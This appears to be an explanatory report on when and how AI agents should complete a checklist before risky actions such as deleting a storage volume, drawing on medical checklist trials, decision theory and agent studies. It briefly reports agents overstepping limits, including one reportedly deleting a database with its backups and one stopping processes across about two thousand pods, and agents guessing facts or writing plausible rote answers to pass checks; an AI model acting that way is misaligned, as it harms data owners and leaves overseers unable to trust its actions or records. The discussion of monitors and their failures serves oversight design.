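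In the BetterBirth trial, 60 of 120 health facilities in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh received a WHO checklist for births and months of coaching in how to use it. *Outcomes of a Coaching-Based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist Program in India* (Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues, 2017) reports that after two months, staff with the checklist carried out 73% of the recommended practices, compared with 42% in the other facilities. The gap had narrowed by 12 months, after the coaching ended. But rates of death and serious harm were almost identical, at 15.1% of births in the facilities with the checklist and 15.3% in the others.

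*The World Health Organization Safe Childbirth Checklist on Essential Birth Practices* (Kaplan, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) combined BetterBirth with trials in Indonesia and Pakistan, covering more than 160,000 births. The checklist raised staff adherence to recommended practices by 24 percentage points, but deaths did not differ significantly in the full sample. In the facilities and months in which observers watched births, there were about ten fewer stillbirths per 1,000 births with the checklist. Kaplan and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the checklist saves lives where staff actually use it. They may be right, but the result covers a minority of the births, and data from the other births do not confirm it.

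Many of the largest gains were in measurement. The list raised the share of births at which staff took the mother's temperature by 53 percentage points, and the newborn's by 46. In the Indian facilities without the list, staff almost never took either. The list therefore succeeded as an intake, because staff established facts they had previously ignored. But recording a fever helps the mother only if someone has the drugs and the skill to treat it, and the facilities with the list were no better supplied than the others.

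Checklists for ward rounds show a similar pattern. *Optimizing ward rounds*, a meta-analysis of methods for making rounds safer, found that checklists greatly improved documentation and slightly shortened stays in intensive care, but had no significant effect on deaths. Deaths are rare enough that these studies could have missed a modest reduction.

### Lists of possible diagnoses

Some diagnostic checklists contain possible diagnoses instead of facts to collect. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (2021), Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues had 90 medical students in Berlin diagnose six simulated patients who were short of breath. Some students received a list of 17 possible diagnoses, which included the correct one for half of the patients. The researchers warned these students that the correct diagnosis might not be on the list.

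| What the student had | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence (10 to 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No list | 49% | 59 |
| An instruction to write down and rank alternatives | 53% | 65 |
| A list without the right diagnosis | 43% | 68 |
| A list with the right diagnosis | 75% | 73 |

The list helped only when it contained the answer. The fall from 49% to 43% was too small to distinguish from chance, but students with the deficient list were clearly more confident and spent more time on each case than students with no list, without being more accurate. Neither version changed how many tests the students ordered or how relevant those tests were, so a list of answers did not help them gather facts better.

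The instruction to consider alternatives had little effect on accuracy. Kämmer and colleagues note that other general checklists, such as reminders to pause and reflect, have also not been shown to reduce errors substantially. Similarly, Lin and colleagues found that a general warning about missing evidence did not clearly change what agents did.

Other studies of diagnostic lists conflict. In *Diagnostic Errors*, trainees in oral surgery made about as many errors with a list of possible diagnoses as without one. *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* cites earlier experiments in which clinicians made fewer errors when they used a checklist to review a diagnosis they had already made, for example from a heart tracing. These studies involve different tasks and kinds of list, so averaging their results would mean little.

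### Why lists help and why they fail

The simplest explanation for why checklists work is that they make up for lapses of memory. The simulated crises support this most directly, since the teams knew the steps but forgot nearly a quarter of them under pressure. The abdominal pain forms may have worked in the same way, or junior doctors may have learned from them what an experienced surgeon would want to know.

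Checklists also prompt team members to talk to each other. The WHO list requires a pause before an operation in which the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses describe their concerns. Haynes and colleagues cite earlier research linking such briefings to fewer complications. A parallel survey in Norway did not find the hoped-for improvement in the general attitude to safety, but operating teams reported that the list helped them handle complex situations.

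A checklist can also give someone the authority to stop a procedure. A nurse who sees a senior doctor skip a step may hesitate to object, but objecting is easier when the hospital has agreed on the steps beforehand and told nurses to speak up. The Michigan programme included this rule, though nobody has measured how much the rule contributed to the programme's success.

Sometimes a checklist leads a hospital to reorganise its work. Three of the eight hospitals in Haynes's study began giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the ward, where delays were common. After such a change, the benefit no longer depends entirely on someone reading the item aloud.

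The most basic cause of failure is that people do not use the list. Staff picked up or consulted the childbirth checklist at 60% of observed births in India, 54% in Pakistan and 36% in Indonesia. Aviation has had the same problem despite its regulations. In 1987, a Northwest Airlines jet crashed after take-off from Detroit, killing 156 people. US investigators found that the crew had not gone through the taxi checklist, which included a check that the wing flaps were extended. An automatic alarm should have warned the crew, but it had no electrical power.

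People may also complete the list without doing what it says. González Mariño warns that the surgical checklist can become a box-ticking routine that gives "an illusion of safety". It is hard to know how common this is, because most studies record only whether a team completed the list, not how. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022), a systematic review published more than a decade after hospitals began using the checklist, describes the research on how teams complete it as scarce.

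Finally, a list can contain the wrong items, or the right items but for users who lack the means to carry them out. The Berlin students had the wrong items for half of their patients. Many of the childbirth facilities lacked the paper charts that staff needed to follow one of the recommended practices.

### How far the analogy holds for agents

Agents do not get tired, but Lin and colleagues found that they often act before collecting evidence, even though they judge that evidence correctly when someone gives it to them. The cause is presumably different from what made operating teams forget steps in a crisis. A checklist could still work, because it prompts the check when it is needed, whatever the reason for the omission.

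The abdominal pain forms are the most encouraging precedent because they helped people who did not yet know what to look for. In the staging case, an agent that has to record what production data the volume holds must at least look for some. It is unknown whether strong models would benefit as much as junior doctors did. They may already be able to identify what an expert would check, in which case the list would only be a reminder.

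In a surgical briefing, a nurse may remember something about the patient, but an agent that fills in a record alone has no colleague to add what it missed. If much of the surgical checklist's effect came from the briefing, an agent using the same items would get only part of that benefit. Sending the record to the people who run the affected system would restore some of the exchange. A billing team, for example, might question an entry that the agent has no reason to doubt.

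Authority and uptake are easier to provide in software than in a hospital. Hospital staff may hesitate to contradict a surgeon or skip the list on a busy afternoon, but a precondition gate can automatically block an action until the required conditions are met. The gate can still fail, as the alarm in Detroit did, so it should be designed to block the action when it is broken. With a working gate, an agent could not proceed with an incomplete form, whereas British doctors left the form incomplete for 23% of patients.

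Enforcing a checklist does not stop box-ticking and could make it worse. Code can easily check that a field is filled in, but not that the answer is true. A language model can produce a plausible entry for any field, so an agent might write "no production data" because the volume's label says "staging". A gate that accepted this answer would record perfect compliance, but it might prevent as little harm as checklists did in Ontario's hospitals, which reported nearly perfect compliance. A better gate would require the result of an actual search instead of the agent's own statement. This is possible for facts that a system records, but much harder for facts that only a person knows.

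Wrong items also become more harmful when code enforces them, because a gate, unlike a nurse, cannot ignore an irrelevant question or raise one that the list omits. The Berlin students' confidence is a warning for anyone who approves an agent's work, because a complete record may look reassuring even if it covers the wrong things.

Hospitals have also struggled to find out which part of a checklist programme works, because staff who have learned the list cannot unlearn it to serve as a control group. Researchers can restart an AI agent on the same task thousands of times, with no memory of earlier attempts. They could give it no list, a list it may ignore, or a list it must complete before acting. Testing an equally long list of irrelevant items as well would show how much of any benefit comes from the questions and how much from the pause, which none of the large surgical studies could do.

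## Deciding which actions need an intake

Every intake takes time, so a policy has to specify which actions justify one. Decision theory can help by providing a way to estimate the value of a fact before anyone learns it. If that value exceeds the resources needed to learn the fact, the agent should learn it before acting.

### The value of information

Ronald Howard, an American engineer, set out the method in *Information Value Theory* (1966), using the example of a construction company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The company doesn't know what its rivals will bid, so it has to balance the chance of winning against the profit if it wins. If it knew the lowest rival bid, it could bid just below it, or drop out if that price would not cover its costs. Howard asked how much the company should pay for that information.

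The answer is the expected value of the best choice made after learning the fact, minus the expected value of the best choice made now:

Value of information = Σₓ P(x) · maxₐ EU(a | x) − maxₐ EU(a)

Here x is a possible answer, P(x) is its probability, and a is an action. EU is expected utility, the average value of an action's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the company's cost could be anything up to $1 million and the lowest rival bid anything up to $2 million, with every amount equally likely. If the company knows neither amount, its best bid is $1.25 million, for an expected profit of about $281,000. Knowing the rival bid would double the expected profit, adding another $281,000. Knowing its own cost exactly would add only about $10,000, because it would shift the company's bid by at most $250,000.

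Asking about a fact is useful only if the answer could change the agent's choice. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent planning a factory's blend of sweets. Correcting the price of maltose changes the most profitable blend, whereas correcting the price of glucose syrup only lowers the maximum profit. The agent therefore gains nothing by asking about the price of glucose syrup.

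### When asking pays

In the staging case, suppose that clearing the right volume is worth B to the company, that the agent has the wrong target with probability p, and that a mistake makes the company worse off by L. Acting at once is then worth B − pL on average. If an intake would always reveal the mistake and let the agent clear the right volume, acting after the intake is worth B, minus the cost of asking, c. The agent should therefore ask when p × L is greater than c. If the intake catches only a share q of the mistakes, the agent should ask when q × p × L is greater than c.

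Asking has drawbacks beyond the time it takes to reply. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats an agent's decision to ask mid-task as a case of Howard's problem, where the drawbacks are interruption and delay.

The rule applies only if the agent would otherwise go ahead. With a 2% chance of a $50,000 loss, going ahead costs $1,000 on average. If emptying the volume saves only $300 in storage fees, the best uninformed choice is to leave it alone. A perfect answer is then worth at most $300, because the company can gain only the saved fees from it.

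Suppose a company's agents carry out 1,000 actions like this one regardless of risk, 2% of those actions have the wrong target, and each question or intake costs $5. Using their own judgement, the agents ask 100 questions and catch 40% of the mistakes, while a required intake catches 80%. These invented figures show which assumptions matter.

| Policy | Cost of asking | Mistakes that get through | Total cost at $50,000 per mistake |
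| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never ask | $0 | 20 | $1,000,000 |
| Agent decides when to ask | $500 | 12 | $600,500 |
| Required intake | $5,000 | 4 | $205,000 |
| Required intake with rote answers | $5,000 | 12 | $605,000 |

The required intake costs ten times as much as the discretionary questions, which hardly matters when a mistake costs $50,000 but does matter for smaller losses. The intake prevents 16 mistakes for $5,000, so it is better than never asking if a mistake costs more than about $313. It prevents eight more mistakes than discretionary asking for an extra $4,500, so it is the better choice of the two if a mistake costs more than about $563. If mistakes were rarer, say one in 1,000 actions, these thresholds would rise to $6,250 and $11,250.

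The last row assumes that people answer by rote, the way clinicians sometimes tick boxes, and that this halves the catch rate. The intake then stops no more mistakes than the agents' own questions do, and it costs $4,500 more whatever the loss per mistake. At $50,000 per mistake, though, the intake would only have to catch 40.5% of mistakes to cost less overall. When a mistake is that expensive, the choice of policy depends almost entirely on which one catches more.

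### The case for a rule

An agent that decides for itself when to ask has to notice what is missing and judge how much it matters. Tang and colleagues tested the second skill with 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning staff. A simulated colleague held facts that were absent from the request and the records. Some of these facts changed the best plan, and many of those were paired with a similar fact that did not. In one task, vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline affected the plan, but vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline did not.

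Excluding one model that asked almost nothing, the agents uncovered 39 to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41% of the twins, only slightly better than an agent that asks at random. On most of the larger tasks, even this small preference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11 questions per task on the larger tasks but learned only 37% of the relevant facts. The models' first plans were unworkable on 5 to 28% of tasks when they had every fact from the start, and on 58 to 98% when they had to ask.

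The test was harder than ordinary work in one respect, because the simulated colleague refused to answer general questions such as "Any other constraints?", which a real dispatcher might well answer. The result still suggests that the 40% catch rate for discretionary asking is not unfairly low, but no comparable evidence supports the 80% rate for a required intake.

With a fixed list, the agent doesn't have to tell important facts from similar ones that don't matter. If the list includes every vehicle's return time, the agent will sometimes ask an unnecessary question, which costs a few dollars. The list also applies whether or not the agent recognizes the danger. This matters because the agents that Ji and colleagues tested were almost as willing to act when a mistake would have done widespread damage as when it would have done less.

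Explicit criteria for checking an action can reduce both missed errors and unnecessary interruptions. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) compared two ways for a second model to check a tool call before it runs. In one, the model judged whether the call was what the user wanted. In the other, it checked whether the tool suited the task, whether each value in the call could be traced to the request or to earlier results, and whether the request had only one reasonable reading. The structured check reduced missed errors from 44.3% to 2.1% on one set of tasks and from 32.4% to 18.7% on another. On the second set, it also interrupted fewer of the runs that had completed the task (13.0% instead of 31.2%). These checks are not an intake, because they test an action against information the agent already has.

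### The case for discretion

The $5 in the example assumes a quick answer. The intake for the staging volume took several minutes and still left one item open. If an agent is trying to end an outage that costs $1,000 a minute, a five-minute intake costs $5,000. With the same 2% chance of error and 80% catch rate, the intake would be worth its cost only if a mistake cost more than $312,500. Emergencies therefore need a shorter list or an exemption, like the one in Michigan's catheter programme.

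A list also covers only what its authors foresaw. An agent may notice something no list mentions, such as someone copying files onto the volume at that moment. If it has discretion, it can ask about whatever looks odd.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) turned Howard's formula into a procedure for agents. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want and drafts a few questions. For each question, it simulates the possible answers and estimates how much they would improve its choice. It asks the question whose estimated gain most exceeds the penalty for asking, or acts if no gain exceeds the penalty. The researchers tested the procedure on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, with varying penalties. In 18 of 20 conditions, it did at least as well as the best alternative, even though they had tuned the alternatives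 by hand for each condition.

This is good evidence for discretion in tasks where the possibilities and payoffs are known. The researchers specified the payoffs, so a correct diagnosis counted ten times as much as a correct animal in the guessing game. But nobody tells an agent that the staging volume might be worth $50,000. And if the model's list of possibilities omits billing records, they get no probability, so the formula assigns no value to asking about them.

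The procedure also evaluates each question on its own, but some facts matter only in combination. In one of Tang's tasks, a 25-minute limit on each ride made no difference by itself but changed the best plan once the other missing facts were known. An agent following the procedure could skip the question about this limit. A fixed list would include the question if its writers had seen the connection.

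The other argument for discretion is that it can avoid unnecessary questions. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin et al., 2026) tests whether models can tell when missing information doesn't matter. In one type of task, a group is choosing an apartment and one member's preference between two options is unknown. If the same apartment is best either way, the model should choose it. If the best apartment depends on the missing preference, the model should ask. If no apartment meets the group's requirements, the model should propose relaxing one, because asking about preferences wouldn't help.

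Half of the 4,320 tasks called for action, and the other half called for a question or a relaxed requirement. GPT-6 Astra made 303 of its 321 errors on tasks that called for action, failing 14% of those tasks and less than 1% of the rest. Claude Sonnet 5 made 468 of its 551 errors on tasks that called for action.

Differences in the tasks may explain why this seems to contradict the studies in which agents acted too readily. Li and colleagues put all the relevant information in the prompt, including a statement of what was unknown. Agents may intervene too often when someone points out a gap and too rarely when they have to discover it themselves. A required list addresses the second problem but could make the first one worse, since it points out more gaps.

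Better instructions may help with the first problem. When Li and colleagues spelled out what an answer had to contain, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.6%. It reached 97.6% when the model also had to give evidence, such as which action would be best under each possible preference. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 85.7% to 94.2% over the same steps. Before adding its own question to an intake, an agent could similarly write down which answer would change its action.

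### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, a possible sign of approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

Anthropic tested how carefully people review permission prompts in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic changed the text of one prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to support replacing prompts with its automatic classifier. The classifier blocked 89% of the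 same commands. Still, the decline over a session suggests that people read prompts less carefully as they receive more of them.

Users are more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, and users may reject one just to refine it. People who tire of prompts can also turn them off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

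So a required intake's catch rate probably depends on how often people face one. Suppose the company in the example requires an intake before only 200 of its 1,000 actions, and that these include 18 of the 20 wrong targets. If people answer carefully, the intake catches 80% of the 18, and the total cost is $281,000. That is more than the $205,000 for careful intakes before every action, but far less than the $605,000 for rote ones. This argument applies only to items that a person has to answer, so a company can more widely require items that software can look up, which do not tire anyone.

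### Sorting actions by what a mistake would do

Companies will rarely know the probability and cost of a mistake well enough to use the formula directly. They can sort actions by three properties that they are more likely to know:

- **Reversibility** is how easily someone can restore the earlier state. A backup makes a deletion reversible only if it survives the deletion. At PocketOS, the agent reportedly deleted the volume-level backups along with the database.
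- **Reach** is who and what the action can affect. Ji and colleagues consider full autonomy reasonable for actions on a single object, such as one code branch, but want a person involved in changes to shared controls.
- **Detectability** is how soon somebody would notice a mistake. It limits reversibility, because a backup that lasts 30 days is no help if the missing records come to light after 40.

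Applied to some typical actions, the sorting might look like this:

| Action | How to undo it | Reach | When a mistake would show | Intake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit a file under version control | One command | The current task | Next test or review | None |
| Delete temporary files the agent has just created | Create them again | The current task | Within the session | None |
| Change a routing rule that many services share | Restore the old rule | Every service behind it | Minutes, if alarms work | Short |
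| Shorten how long a system keeps its logs | Impossible for logs already gone | Everyone who uses the logs | When someone needs an old log | Full |
| Pay an invoice into a new bank account | Ask the bank or recipient to return the money | Payer and supplier | When the supplier complains | Full |
| Prescribe a new drug | Stop the drug, though harm may remain | One patient | Perhaps only when symptoms appear | Full |
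| Empty a storage volume | Restore a separate backup, if one exists | Every system that uses the volume | Perhaps at the next billing run | Full |

An action needs no intake if a mistake would be easy to undo, affect only the current task and show up in time to fix it. An action needs a full intake if a mistake could be permanent, or could stay hidden until it becomes permanent. For actions in between, a short intake can establish what the change affects and how to reverse it. The agent can still ask further questions before any action.

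These classes depend on the operation, so a misleading label on staging-02 doesn't change the class. The exemption for temporary files covers only files the agent created in the same session, which the harness can check in its own log. A company can move an action into a lower class by making it reversible, for example by having the agent disconnect the volume for a month before anyone deletes it.

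An action's reach has to include how many times the agent repeats it. Anthropic describes an incident in which Claude tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which some systems run software. Stopping processes in that many pods should require an intake, even if doing so in one pod might not. Similarly, a limit on single payments does little if an agent can split a large payment into small ones.

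Claude Code's auto mode already sorts actions in a similar way. Its classifier does not check read-only tools or edits to files inside the project, which a user can review through version control. In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. This suggests that a model may be more reliable at recognising a dangerous type of action than at deciding whether a particular one is justified. A rule requiring an intake for every action of a dangerous type would depend only on the model recognising the type.

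### What official guidance says

Governments have begun to recommend special treatment for similar actions. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a framework for agents that advises organisations to define checkpoints that require human approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also recommends regular audits of human oversight, because people may trust a capable agent too readily. Organisations should also limit agents' autonomy and their access to tools and data from the start, according to the responsible ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

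In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the agencies want to keep human approval for high-impact actions.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consulting firm Capgemini, has no official force but goes into more detail. It recommends that organisations list the actions an agent may take, those it may take only under certain conditions, and those it may never take. They should also keep a register of "consequential events", those that significantly affect matters such as money, safety or legal obligations, and attach a checkpoint to each. Irreversible actions should have stricter limits. The Forum warns that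 frequent checkpoints can turn into routine approvals, so it advises concentrating human review on consequential events.

In all three sets of guidance, the safeguard for these classes is a person's approval or review. An organisation could combine this with an intake by attaching the intake record to the approval request. Someone asked to approve the deletion on staging-02 would then see the active billing job and the unanswered question about production data next to the command.

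## Writing the list

An organisation that decides to require an intake before an action such as deleting stored data must then choose the items. There is no established method for this. According to *Design Guidance for Emergency and Abnormal Checklists in Aviation* (Burian, 2006), even writers of emergency checklists in aviation work mostly from the aircraft's system requirements, precedent and their own judgement. Writers of an intake for agents have similar material: the command the agent will run, the organisation's rules, and the record of what has gone wrong before.

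### Four facts for any action

At a minimum, the agent needs to know which operation to carry out, on exactly which object, in which environment, and on whose authority. The first three come from the access-control standard that Ji and colleagues used. Authority belongs on the list because the person giving an instruction may not be entitled to give it. The engineer may be allowed to clear staging volumes but not billing records, which belong to another team.

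*If unsure, ask. Never guess* (AnnaSoft, 2026), a forum post that reports no tests, proposes a different minimum: when the action should happen, what the user calls it, and what the system calls it. Recording both names would show that "clear out" might become a command to delete the whole volume. But the list omits the object of the action, so an agent could complete it and still empty the wrong volume. AnnaSoft's advice to write one list per action, instead of one per tool, is more useful, because the same storage tool may be able to list, resize and empty volumes, and the agent needs very different facts for each.

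### Tying a name to one record

The object is the hardest of the four to establish. People refer to things by names and descriptions, but a command needs the identifier of a single record. Connecting the two is called entity binding. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) defines a binding failure as choosing the right tool but applying it to the wrong record, such as emailing the wrong Alex.

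Their remedy starts by listing the kinds of record each tool needs. Sending an email requires a recipient and may involve a thread and an attachment. For each name in the request, the agent gathers every plausible candidate and scores how well it fits. It accepts the best candidate only if that candidate's score exceeds a threshold and beats the second-best score by a set margin. Suppose staging-02 scores 0.85 and staging-01 scores 0.80. With a threshold of 0.7 and a margin of 0.2, staging-02 passes the first test but fails the second, so the agent has to ask. The agent should also record the evidence for its choice, such as the record's owner or date.

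Suresh Babu and Indukuri tested six methods on 60 office tasks with five models. The agent never used the wrong tool. It acted on the wrong record in 24 to 26% of runs with the four methods that required it to act, and in none with the two that let it hold back. But with those two, it completed only 26 to 32% of the tasks, compared with 74 to 75% with the other four.

That is a major drawback. The published rates imply that only five of the 60 tasks had no recoverable answer, yet the cautious agents held back in more than two thirds of runs. The paper reports no unnecessary questions, but it counts them only on tasks with a single plausible candidate. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the completion figures are lower than they would be in a real workplace. The model also applied the threshold and margin from written instructions, without calibrated scores, and better scoring might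 avoid some of the delays.

The errors were concentrated in a few kinds of task. When the right record depended on time, as with one of several launch meetings, agents that had to act chose wrongly in 90 to 100% of runs. They made no errors with near-duplicate records or different versions of a document. The description "the old staging volume" also depends on time, so the engineer should choose from a list of candidates.

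A target item should therefore accept only an identifier that the agent has copied from a lookup. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic, 2026) applies this rule in a harness for in-car assistants, which may use only identifiers that appeared in an earlier tool result. The rule stops an agent from inventing a volume's identifier, but not from copying the wrong one. Even the correct identifier doesn't show what else is on the volume.

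### Items from commands, rules and incidents

The list's writer can easily find more items in the command's arguments, which are the values the agent has to fill in. A deletion command might need the volume's identifier, the region of its data centre and a setting for whether to delete the backups too. If the list has no item for one of these, the agent may guess the value.

But a command's arguments cover only part of what an agent needs to check. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) broke an airline's customer-service policy into 43 requirements. An automatic check could verify 14 of them, such as the limit of five passengers per booking, from the command alone. Checking the other 29 required the conversation or an earlier lookup, for example to see whether the customer had agreed to the details or had already flown part of the trip.

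Many of these items come from written rules, and in some fields, such as financial advice, the law specifies part of the list. Prohibitions need particular attention because Huang and colleagues found that agents rarely ask about limits nobody has mentioned.

A language model can draft items from a policy, but someone has to check them. Kang and colleagues had GPT 5.4 write lists for the airline and compared the 48 resulting items with the policy by hand. The lists covered 34 of the 43 requirements exactly and eight partly, and omitted one, a ban on changing cabin class after the passenger has flown part of the trip. Two items had no basis in the policy, and the lists gave some passengers three free bags instead of four. A reviewer who read only the lists would probably miss the omission, so the reviewer also has to check each requirement in the policy against the lists.

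Incidents reveal facts that nobody thought to put in a policy. The PocketOS case, for example, suggests asking whether a backup would survive the deletion, not just whether one exists.

The designers of the WHO surgical checklist had little data on errors, so they relied on experts' estimates of where errors occur. Weiser, Haynes and colleagues (2010) explain in *Perspectives in quality* that the designers wanted only "killer items", the steps that staff often overlook and that endanger the patient most when missed. Each item also had to lead to a corrective action. For an agent, that means an item should be able to stop the action, change it or send the agent to another source.

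### Turning a policy into questions

JevAct, a system described in *Think Before You Act* (2026), automates much of the work of turning a policy into a list. A language model reads the policy and writes 12 to 20 yes-or-no questions for each tool that changes a record. Each question has to test one fact, require no calculation, and be answerable from the conversation and the agent's lookups. One question about cancelling a flight is whether the customer requested the cancellation or only asked about it.

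The model then combines the questions into a rule. This step is necessary because policies contain alternatives. The airline, for example, allows a cancellation if any one of four conditions holds, so requiring a "yes" to all four would block valid requests. The model also writes code for dates and sums. A round of corrections to this code reduced the share of correct actions it wrongly flagged from 11.3% to 1.4%.

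JevAct also prepares a list of steps for phone-support agents to complete before they give up and transfer a customer. The most important instruction for writing this list is that "a condition that was never discussed is not ruled out". Without it, the model turned the step "enable roaming" into a question that also counted as settled if the customer was not travelling, so the step looked settled when nobody had mentioned travel. With the instruction, asking whether the customer is travelling became its own step. Likewise, in the staging case, the agent can't conclude that the volume holds no production data just because nobody has mentioned any.

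The system then runs the questions on logged actions and drops any that produce a confident finding of a violation on more than 10% of a tool's calls. This removed 17 of 86 airline questions and 5 of 75 phone support questions. The reasoning is that real violations are rare, so a question that flags many calls is probably unanswerable or irrelevant.

That assumption would be dangerous for an intake because agents often act before checking. If most agents delete volumes without looking for production data, a question about whether they looked would flag most deletions, and the 10% rule would discard the most valuable item on the list. JevAct drops a step from its phone-support list only if the step flags more than 5% of transfers in cases the agent went on to solve. This filter is safer, but it requires knowing how the logged cases turned out.

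Questions drawn from a policy also miss errors that break no policy. Of 101 incorrect actions in JevAct's airline logs, 42 violated none of the questions, because the questions mostly reflect the policy rather than what the customer wanted. The items on operation and target have to catch these errors.

### Choosing the form of the items

A list can be fixed or branching. A branching list skips items that don't apply, which saves time but makes later questions depend on earlier answers. If the production questions appeared only for volumes with a "production" tag, the agent would never reach them for an untagged volume like staging-02, even if it held production data. Choosing questions by the operation is safer than choosing them by a label, as it is when sorting actions into classes.

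A fixed list needs a "not applicable" value. Kang and colleagues tested a version in which the checking model saw only the list and had to block an action if any item failed, and it blocked 60.1% of attempted changes. When the model also saw the policy and could treat items as inapplicable, it blocked 44.1%, and agents succeeded more often on tasks that required a change (44.2% instead of 28.8%). The two versions differed in both strictness and the text the model saw, so the gain may not come entirely from the exemptions.

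Making a list more complete also makes it longer. The surgical checklist's designers aimed for 60 to 90 seconds in most situations. *Human factors of flight-deck checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1991), a NASA study, criticises lists of as many as 76 items because people are more likely to skip items as a list grows. Length matters less for items that software looks up, but each one can still wrongly block sound actions. If each blocks one sound action in 100, independently of the others, a list of eight blocks about 8% of sound actions and a list of 20 about 18%.

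Pilots often respond to a checklist item with "set" or "checked", which they can say out of habit. Degani and Wiener recommend stating the actual value, such as the flap angle. An intake can likewise require a backup's date and location instead of "backup checked". Answers chosen from a fixed list let software compare records, but each option has to be precise. AnnaSoft's sample record includes the answer "partial" to a question about whether the scope is clear, which doesn't make clear whether the agent may proceed. Free text is better for explanations, which a person will have to read anyway.

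**What "unknown" triggers.** AnnaSoft proposes that any unknown should make the agent ask or wait, and that each item should specify how to verify it and what the agent may do if it cannot. JevAct's check on changes to records instead lets an uncertain answer pass. This avoids false alarms and may suit a flight booking, but it is a poor default for a permanent deletion. The response can also differ between items. If the agent cannot find a backup, it can make one, but if it cannot find out who owns the data, it has to wait.

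A limit on how old a fact may be is simple, but it helps more to know what could make the fact outdated. In Bouchekir and colleagues' harness, a reading stays valid until an action might have changed it. If that action failed or had unpredictable effects, the value becomes "unknown". This works less well for a shared volume, because other people's actions do not appear in the agent's own log. Degani and Wiener suggest repeating only the few critical items that late information can change, such as the flap setting after a change of runway. For the staging volume, the agent would check the connected systems again immediately before the deletion.

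### The list for the staging volume

A first draft for emptying or deleting a storage volume might have eight items:

| Item | Accepted answers | Source | If unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operation | Delete the files, or delete the volume | Engineer | Ask |
| Target | One volume identifier | Engineer's choice from the provider's list | Ask, naming the candidates |
| Authority | Names of the data's owners and their replies | Ownership register and the owners | Wait |
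| Systems using the volume | Their names, or "none found" | Provider's list of connections | Wait |
| Production data on the volume | Yes or no, with the search result | Search of the files, then the billing team | Wait |
| Backup that would survive | Date and location | Backup log | Make a backup |
| Duty to keep the data | Yes, with an end date, or no | Data-retention policy | Ask the policy's owner |
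| Data-centre region | Region code | Provider's record of the volume | Look it up |

"Unknown" is also a valid answer in every row. The list has no separate row for the environment, because the rows on connected systems and production data are a better test of it than the "staging" tag. Both rows are necessary, since a billing job that runs once a month may not be connected when the agent looks. The agent should contact the data's owners first, because they will probably take the longest to reply.

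The last item, the volume's region, should go because the agent's decision doesn't depend on whether the volume is in Frankfurt or Virginia. If the region affects how long the company must keep the data, the item on that duty covers it. The deletion command does need a region, but the identifier already picks out one volume, so the harness can copy the region code from the provider's record without anyone answering a question.

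This also meets Weiser and colleagues' condition that hospitals adapting the surgical checklist remove a safety step only if another process ensures it happens. They tried each draft with one team before using it elsewhere, and found that some steps that had seemed self-evident were unclear. An engineer trying this draft might ask whether a copy of production data made for testing counts as production data. The list's writers would have to settle that before an agent could answer the item consistently.

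## Getting the items answered

Once the list exists, the agent has to fill it in. For most items, it can look in a record, inspect the system with a tool, or ask a person. A sensible default is to look first and ask people only about what remains. When looking, the agent should use read-only tools, which can show information such as a list of volumes but cannot change anything.

### Records first, then people

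*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) separates facts about the user, such as preferences and intentions, from facts about the world, such as the state of a system or the rules in force. In the staging case, only the engineer knows whether "clear out" means deleting the files or the whole volume. But the cloud provider's list of connections is more reliable than the engineer's memory for finding out which systems use staging-02.

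Looking for an answer before asking also saves people's attention, which agents tend to waste. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities. Of the 609 questions the models asked, 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated, and only 24% were about one the user had left out.

In *EA-Bench*, Xu, Wan and Zhao (2026) found the same habit when they gave nine models office and shopping tasks with missing, contradictory or irrelevant information. One model asked for a delivery address that was in the task file. More often, the models guessed. In 22.7% of the successful runs on the easier tasks with flawed instructions, the agent succeeded without obtaining all the facts that the result depended on. Other guesses failed. In one task, the number of pads to buy for a camping trip depended on whether to count some that a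 friend had promised. GPT-5.5 decided not to count them, ordered four and failed. It had passed the same task when the instructions said whether to count them.

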